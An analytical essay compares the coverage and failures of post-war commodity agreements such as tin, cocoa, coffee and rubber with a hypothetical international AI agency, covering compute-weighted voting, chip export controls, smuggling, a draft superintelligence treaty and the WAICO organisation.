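Outside producers undermined the price set by the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) but did not destroy the organisation. OPEC produced about half the world's oil in the early 1970s. High prices then encouraged production in Alaska, the Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea, and the World Bank's review puts OPEC's share below 30 percent by 1983. Saudi Arabia tried to hold the price by cutting its own output, which had fallen by almost two-thirds by 1985, according to the World Bank's *Set up to fail?*. It then raised production again, and the price fell below $8 a barrel by April 1986. OPEC survived because it stopped setting official prices and kept only its production quotas. It also had no buffer stock financed by bank loans. In 2016 OPEC brought ten non-members into a joint production cut.

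### Seven agreements compared

The post-war wheat agreement covered about 20 percent of world output, the lowest share of any post-war agreement, while the others averaged about 65 percent. Yet when the World Bank compared years with and without agreements, only wheat and tin had steadier prices under an agreement. But production is a poor measure of coverage for wheat, because countries eat much of what they grow, and members supplied most of the world's wheat exports. The wheat agreement also ended in 1971, before the commodity boom of the 1970s, so wheat's steadier prices may owe more to the period than to the treaty.

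In the same World Bank figures, only sugar prices were clearly more volatile while an agreement was in force. This raises doubts about a stronger claim in *Policy Lessons from International Commodity Agreements* (Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, 2026), which says that the non-oil agreements all failed or disbanded, "often amplifying price volatility".

The table below compares the agreements by what happened to their price support. It lists the 1980 and 1986 cocoa agreements separately because Côte d'Ivoire joined only the second.

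| Agreement | Coverage | Main outsiders | Outcome | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 1949–71 | About 20% of production, but most exports | Countries growing most of the world's wheat | Prices fell below the minimum | Exporters would no longer hold large stocks |
| Sugar, 1977–84 | Excluded the largest net exporter | European Community | Members did not renew quotas | Probably outside exports, though the evidence is thin |
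| Tin, 1982–85 | 59% of mine output, falling to 44% | Brazil, Bolivia, China, United States | Default in October 1985 | High floor and heavy borrowing, made worse by outsiders |
| Cocoa, 1980 | 72% of exports | Côte d'Ivoire, United States | Purchases stopped with the price below the floor | Too little money for the price |
| Cocoa, 1986 | 90% of exports | Malaysia, United States | Stock reached its limit in March 1988 | Overproduction, mostly by members |
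| Coffee, 1983–89 | 99% of production | Soviet bloc, as a buyer | Quotas suspended in July 1989 | Disputes over quota shares and cheap sales to non-members |
| Rubber, 1979–99 | Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand all belonged | None among the three main producers until the end | Producers withdrew and the stock was sold | Exchange rates and producers' dissatisfaction |

The 1986 cocoa agreement and the coffee agreement show that high coverage was not enough, but this is consistent with Prest's claim that high coverage is necessary. An agreement that supported a price for many years with a small share of the market would disprove the claim, and the table contains no clear example. Tin offers some support for the claim. For about 25 years, council members mined nearly 90 percent of the tin produced outside the communist countries, and the council defaulted within four years of a sharp fall in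 that share.

The World Bank's account of the rise and collapse of supply management compares average inflation-adjusted prices in the three years before each agreement ended with those in the three years after. Prices fell by about half for tin, sugar and both main types of coffee, rose for wheat and cocoa, and did not change for rubber. Prices would be expected to fall by half if an agreement had kept them too high, but the fall could also come from exporters and stock managers selling what they had held back. The cocoa result is weak evidence either way, because the agreement's stock had been full since 1988, five years before the agreement expired in 1993.

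### Rubber and the falling currencies

The rubber agreement is the clearest case of an agreement that failed even though no large producer stayed outside it. Its price range followed an index of the currencies of Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, its main producers. These currencies fell steeply against the dollar during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. The price of rubber in local currency therefore rose even though demand was weak, and the agreement's rules required the manager to sell.

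Suppose rubber costs $1.00 a kilogram and a dollar buys 2.5 units of local currency, so the local price is 2.50. The manager has to sell if the local price goes above 3.00. A crisis then cuts the dollar price to $0.80, but a dollar now buys 4 units, so the local price rises to 3.20. The manager has to sell even though the dollar price has fallen by a fifth, and his sales push that price down further.

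Producers had already lost patience with downward revisions of the price range. According to the World Bank, the agreement collapsed in 1999 after major producers withdrew, and sales from its stock then flooded the market. Their departure ended the agreement, but they became outsiders only when it was already failing, and they left because of its poor results.

The rubber and tin agreements both suffered because their rules tied them to particular currencies. The floor price of tin fell in pounds, but the council's debts did not. The price of rubber rose in local currency, which forced the manager to sell into a weak market. More members would not have corrected either rule.

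### Vietnam's small part in the coffee collapse

The World Bank's review says that Vietnam's rise as a major exporter undermined the coffee agreement, which collapsed in 1989. Vietnam's export figures do not support this. The figures for the 1980s come from IndexMundi, a website that republishes commodity statistics, and those for the 1990s come from the International Coffee Organization's *Exports of all forms of coffee by all exporting countries*.

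| Year | Vietnam's exports (thousand bags) | Share of world exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 157 | about 0.2% |
| 1988 | 567 | about 0.7% |
| 1989 | 800 | about 1% |
| 1990 | 1,145 | 1.4% |
| 1993 | 2,072 | 2.8% |
| 1996 | 3,779 | 4.9% |
| 1999 | 7,727 | 9.0% |

*The 1985 share uses coffee agreement members' total exports in 1984/85. The 1988 and 1989 shares use the world total for 1990.*

In 1988, the last full year of quotas, Vietnam sold less than 1 percent of the world's coffee. Indonesia, a member, had sold more than four times as much to non-members alone in 1984/85. Vietnam's great expansion came after the quotas ended.

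Vietnam's expansion could still have contributed to the coffee agreement's failure if negotiators saw it coming, since some of the coffee Vietnam sold in the early 1990s came from trees planted before 1989. The World Bank's account of supply management says the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe helped Vietnam develop its coffee industry because they wanted supplies from outside the agreement. But the disputes of 1989 were about discounts to non-members and how to divide the quotas. The World Bank's earlier article, *Set up to fail?*, says members suspended the agreement because key producers could not agree on quotas, and this explanation fits the evidence much better than Vietnam's expansion does.

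The important shift in production was among the members. Pieterse and Silvis say that Brazil's declining share of production and stocks made it harder to decide on quotas and prices. Brazil had once dominated the agreement, and as its share fell, other exporters wanted larger quotas. By 1999, Vietnam exported 9 percent of the world's coffee and could have become a serious obstacle to new quotas, but members had already gone ten years without quotas.

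### Why seven cases cannot settle the cause

Every non-oil agreement eventually stopped supporting its price, so there is no lasting success to compare with the failures. The agreements also used different tools, and often had several weaknesses at once. Large outsiders, a high price and too little money are three possible causes of failure, and they can combine in eight ways. Seven agreements cannot cover all eight, and tin in 1982 and cocoa in 1980 both had all three weaknesses. No buffer stock agreement had large outsiders but also a modest price and plenty of money, which would have come closest to showing the effect of outsiders alone.

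Governments also had reasons for staying out. Côte d'Ivoire refused to join the 1980 cocoa agreement because of its pricing rule, and rubber producers left an agreement that was serving them badly. In such cases, a flaw in the treaty can cause both the absence and the failure, so a simple comparison would misleadingly suggest that the absence caused the failure.

The failure of one agreement also weakened others. Gilbert (1995), in *International commodity control*, argues that governments had once worked to solve the agreements' problems because they believed steadier prices would help producers. After the tin agreement collapsed, many came to believe that agreements could not work. Producers became less willing to settle their differences, and consumer governments grew more suspicious. Development policy was also moving away from central marketing boards and quotas towards competition.

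The tin default helps to explain why governments did not repair the cocoa and coffee agreements in the late 1980s. It cannot explain the end of the sugar quotas, which came earlier, in 1984, and the rubber agreement lasted another 14 years after the default. But if the default did weaken the agreements that failed after it, their failures are not independent evidence. The recession and strong dollar of the early 1980s also hit several commodity markets at once.

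Detailed models of single markets, like Smith and Schink's for tin, could separate the causes better than comparisons between agreements. Researchers could simulate the tin market from 1982 to 1985 with Brazil's exports held at their 1981 level, then with a lower price floor, and then with both. The third run is needed because a lower floor would also have slowed the growth in Brazil's exports somewhat, so adding the first two effects would count some of the same tin twice.

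## Frontier compute outside an AI agency

No AI agency with compute-weighted votes exists, and no one seems to have published a proposal for one. The closest proposal is a 2025 draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge because they lead in AI, but it has no voting formula. Applying the commodity agreements' rules to estimates of each country's AI chips gives a rough idea of what compute-weighted votes would do.

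### Who has the compute

The newest estimates by country are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10 percent was in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together had the remaining 18 percent.

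Other ways of counting give different shares. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China 15 percent. Counting by owner, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent.

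| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up, 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Where large clusters stood, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Who owned the chips, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Including it would raise China's share by ownership from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

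An agency would also have to decide which country to credit with each data centre's compute. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to an American company and run a Chinese company's models. The votes for its compute could go to Malaysia for hosting it, to the United States for owning it, or to China for using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent it over the internet. The tin council had an easier job, since it could credit each tonne of tin to the country that mined it.

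### One thousand votes by compute

Suppose an agency divides 1,000 votes in proportion to compute, using the 72, 10 and 18 percent shares. Like the 1980 cocoa agreement, it divides the votes among members only, but its treaty takes effect only when countries with 80 percent of the world's compute have joined.

| Who joins | US votes | Chinese votes | All other countries' votes | Compute covered | Reaches 80%? |
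|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | 720 | 100 | 180 | 100% | Yes |
| All but the United States | – | 357 | 643 | 28% | No |
| All but China | 800 | – | 200 | 90% | Yes |
| Only the United States and China | 878 | 122 | – | 82% | Yes |

If the United States stayed out, China's votes would more than triple, but the agency would cover little more than a quarter of the world's compute.

Only the United States could block this treaty by refusing to join. Lowering the threshold to 65 percent, or even 30, would not change that, because the rest of the world has only 28 percent of the compute. China could do the same only if the threshold were above 90 percent. The United States and China could start the agency by themselves.

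If the United States joined, it would have 720 of the 1,000 votes, more than two-thirds, so it could pass any decision alone. The 1980 cocoa agreement guarded against this partly by capping each member at 300 votes. If the AI agency used the same cap and shared the excess votes in proportion to compute, the United States would have 300 votes, China 250 and all other countries together 450. China and the others could then pass a two-thirds decision even if the United States objected.

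Neither version seems likely to be accepted by both sides. The American government would be reluctant to accept a cap that lets countries with 28 percent of the compute set rules for the other 72 percent. Without the cap, the other countries would join an agency where they could never win a vote.

The votes would also go out of date quickly. Stanford University's AI institute estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents (Stanford HAI, 2026). At that rate, less than a third of today's compute existed a year ago. If a country's share had grown from 2 percent to 10 percent in that year, votes based on last year's figures would give it 20 votes instead of 100. The export figures in the 1980 cocoa agreement were already out of date, even though cocoa output changes far more slowly than compute.

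### Belfield's plan to deny chips to outsiders

Members of the cocoa and coffee agreements could only make it harder for outsiders to sell, for example by limiting imports of outsiders' coffee, but members of an AI agency might be able to stop outsiders from buying the chips they need.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two linked institutions modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would check how each country regulates its most advanced AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries from importing state-of-the-art chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. The controls would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later add security features in the chips themselves.

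Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest AI companies, since nobody else could afford the largest training runs.

Suppose the ban works perfectly against a country that holds 10 percent of the world's compute and makes no chips. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the country's share falls to 3 percent after one year and to less than 1 percent after two. A cocoa or tin producer that stayed outside an agreement could still expand its output, but this country could add almost no compute.

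Compute-weighted votes would make the penalty permanent. If the country joined after two years, it would have about 9 votes instead of 100. By contrast, Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa output grew while it was outside, so it had a larger share when it joined in 1986. With compute-weighted votes, a government that expected to join eventually would have a strong reason to join at once, but one that had already fallen behind would have little to gain from joining later. Belfield doesn't propose weighting votes by compute, and an agency that wanted latecomers to join would probably do better without that weighting.

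Belfield says openly that the plan depends on AI continuing to improve mainly through more compute. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites could achieve the same results with fewer chips, the case for the plan would be much weaker.

### A treaty that begins with the United States and China

The strictest of these proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, perhaps for decades, to progress towards AI that is much better than people at every mental task.

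The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 calculations a second, so 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 calculations.

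Scher and colleagues propose that an Executive Council govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They would allow other powerful countries to join later, but want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The wider coalition would try to recruit as many countries as possible.

The proposal depends on everyone taking part because others could soon catch up. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

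They expect most governments to join once they understand the risks, with security and access to AI infrastructure as further inducements. The draft provides for export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans against those that still refuse. Members would also disrupt an outsider's superintelligence project if necessary. No commodity agreement went nearly that far. The coffee agreement's harshest measure against countries that left was to cut members' purchases from them to 70 percent of past levels.

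Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI by joining. A government that considers the danger remote has little reason to give up such a lead.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is open to any country. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more followed soon after. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The number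 had reached 38 by 9 November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

The United States had not joined WAICO by late 2026. SESEC's list of members also doesn't include Japan, Britain or any European Union country. The 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. But the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so the members can have at most 28 percent between them. Their real share must be well below that, since so many rich countries are outside.

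According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the treaty's council includes all members and decides by consensus. If consensus proves impossible, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. Votes are not weighted by compute, population or money, so China would have the same vote as Dominica. If all 38 countries ratify, at least 26 must attend, and 18 votes can carry a decision if only 26 attend and all of them vote.

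The treaty takes effect after any three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it, and its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Magliveras warns that an organisation with only a handful of members would have an uncertain future. With three members, any two that agreed could meet and make decisions for the whole organisation.

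WAICO can work with such a low threshold because it doesn't ask its members to limit their AI. It deals only with civilian uses, and its tasks include training people, coordinating technical standards, encouraging open-source AI, and matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them. Members pay annual dues on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the council may also accept money from companies and individuals. The American absence may deprive WAICO of money and expertise, but it doesn't undo what the members have agreed to do.

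Before the treaty was signed, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and sets of rules. Only a 2023 Chinese initiative shared its combination of open membership, no test of political values and a focus on development. Most Western-led bodies concentrated on safety and rights, and several admitted only governments that shared their values. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as giving up agreement on values for broader membership. Hard limits on model training would be difficult to add later, because many members joined for technology and skills training.

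### What American chip controls have achieved

US export controls already deny advanced chips to China, which makes China the best available test of Belfield's idea. The test is imperfect because China is a large economy with its own chipmakers, and because one government imposes the controls rather than an agency with many members.

The controls seem to have had a large effect on hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

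Smuggling has weakened the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. In 1983, Singapore's trade records pointed to tin smuggling in much the same way.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally allowed this, with some restrictions on users and uses. That changed on 19 November 2026, under a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

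The effect on Chinese models is harder to judge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka put it about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, so the estimated gap depends on what the tests measure. Neither comparison covers models that companies have not released.

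The gap was only three months after years of export controls, but those controls had large loopholes. Moonshot and its competitors had been able to rent chips abroad for almost all of that time, and Raschka made his comparison two weeks after the new rule took effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign chips. If that is right, the gap should widen during 2027.

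Open-weight models also limit what denying a country chips can achieve. Unlike tin or cocoa, a model can be copied, so a country that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model can download one that is a few months old. It would still need a lot of chips to run the model for millions of users, but not for a small team.

China's position also suggests that compute is a poor basis for votes if the aim is to reflect a country's importance in AI. China has between 5 and 15 percent of the world's compute, yet one of its companies is about three months behind the best public models. This is possible partly because, as Epoch AI points out, the best-known AI companies use only some of the world's AI chips. Where a country has a lot of compute, most of it may serve ordinary customers.

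### Where the comparison with commodities holds

If an AI agency allocated votes by compute, only its members' compute would count, just as only members' exports counted when cocoa agreements allocated votes. If China stayed out, the members would share the votes it would have held but would gain no control over its data centres.

Restraint by an agency's members would also make it more rewarding to stay outside. Producers outside the commodity agreements benefited from higher prices, whereas an AI developer outside the agency would benefit by gaining on its competitors. If members stopped training stronger models, an outsider three months behind would catch up within three months and could then take the lead, along with any customers and military advantages that came with it.

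Members that stopped large training runs would need fewer new chips, which could make chips cheaper for everyone else. Tin members also helped outsiders, but by raising the price of the tin that outsiders sold. Unless the agency also controlled chip exports, its members' restraint would make their rivals' data centres cheaper to build.

### Where it breaks down

An AI agency would not support a price, so much of what went wrong in the tin and cocoa agreements has no equivalent. It would have no buffer stock to finance and no floor price to lower, though it could run short of money for inspections.

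A country that stays outside an AI agency and trains a dangerous AI may also harm itself first. Brazil, by contrast, did well out of extra tin exports until the price collapsed, whatever the effect on members. A government that takes the danger of AI seriously therefore has its own reason for restraint, and Scher and colleagues rely on this when they predict that governments will join once they understand the risks. Their prediction may fail for a government that dismisses the danger and sees only an opportunity to get ahead. Governments did not disagree in this way about tin, because every producer could see the price.

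The largest difference is that a small outsider could do more harm in AI. A country with 1 percent of the world's tin could add only a little to supply. An AI developer with 1,000 H100 chips could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 calculations in about 23 days. Those chips would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices and make up 0.006 percent of the world's compute, too little for even one of the 1,000 votes. In about three months, the developer could use them to complete a training run as large as that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

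Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP may be far too low. If the limit were a hundred times higher, at 10^26, reaching it in the same 23 days would take 100,000 chips, still only 0.6 percent of the world's compute. An agency that included every country but China would cover 90 percent of compute. That would be excellent coverage for a commodity agreement, but it would leave about 1.7 million H100-equivalents outside.

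The concentrated supply of chips partly makes up for this. Brazil had its own tin, and nobody could stop miners from digging it up. But according to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by Nvidia supply more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute. If the governments with jurisdiction over those companies belong to the agency, it can deny outsiders chips that they cannot easily replace.

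But the agency would then need those particular governments to join. The United States could keep the treaty from taking effect, or make a chip ban pointless by staying out and selling to everyone. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would need a special arrangement to take part, as it has at the World Trade Organization. Compute-weighted votes would not reflect Taiwan's importance, because they count chips where people use them rather than where factories make them. An AI agency that relied on chip controls might need separate blocs of votes for the countries that make chips and those that use them, similar to the blocs in the commodity agreements.

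### A few large holders or many countries

The main argument for starting with a few countries is speed. The United States and China together have 82 percent of the compute and do most frontier AI development. Two governments can negotiate faster than 38 and can quickly change a limit on training when better algorithms make it obsolete. If both agreed to a limit, they would also have the means to press others to accept it.

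A small council can still deadlock. In 1985 Malaysia alone stopped the tin council from lowering its floor price, even as the money ran out. On a council of two, each government could block every change, and an argument over trade or Taiwan might stop the agency from working. A two-member agency would also be hard to present as legitimate. When WAICO was founded, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

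A more practical reason to want many members is that a thousand chips could be in any country. Inspectors need permission to enter data centres, and customs officers have to notice when servers go missing between ports. Small countries with hardly any compute can matter a great deal for this work. Compute-weighted voting would give them almost no influence, so they would need another reason to join, such as access to chips.

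WAICO shows that many governments will join an AI organisation quickly when it offers help and requires little besides dues, but not that they would accept inspections. Many cocoa and tin producers joined agreements with real obligations because they expected a better price, and an agency that limits AI would have to offer something comparable. Belfield proposes offering chips, which would appeal to a country that wants to build data centres but mean little to one that can't afford them.

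It seems better for an agency that restricts training to begin with the United States, China and the main chip-making economies, because without them it would have nothing to enforce. But these founding members could not wait long to bring in other countries. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a developer elsewhere would take a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China. A developer today could start from a downloaded Chinese model, which probably shortens the time. Malaysia would be one of the first countries to approach, because billions of dollars of servers are missing from its export records. It already belongs to WAICO, but WAICO's tasks do not include tracking chips.
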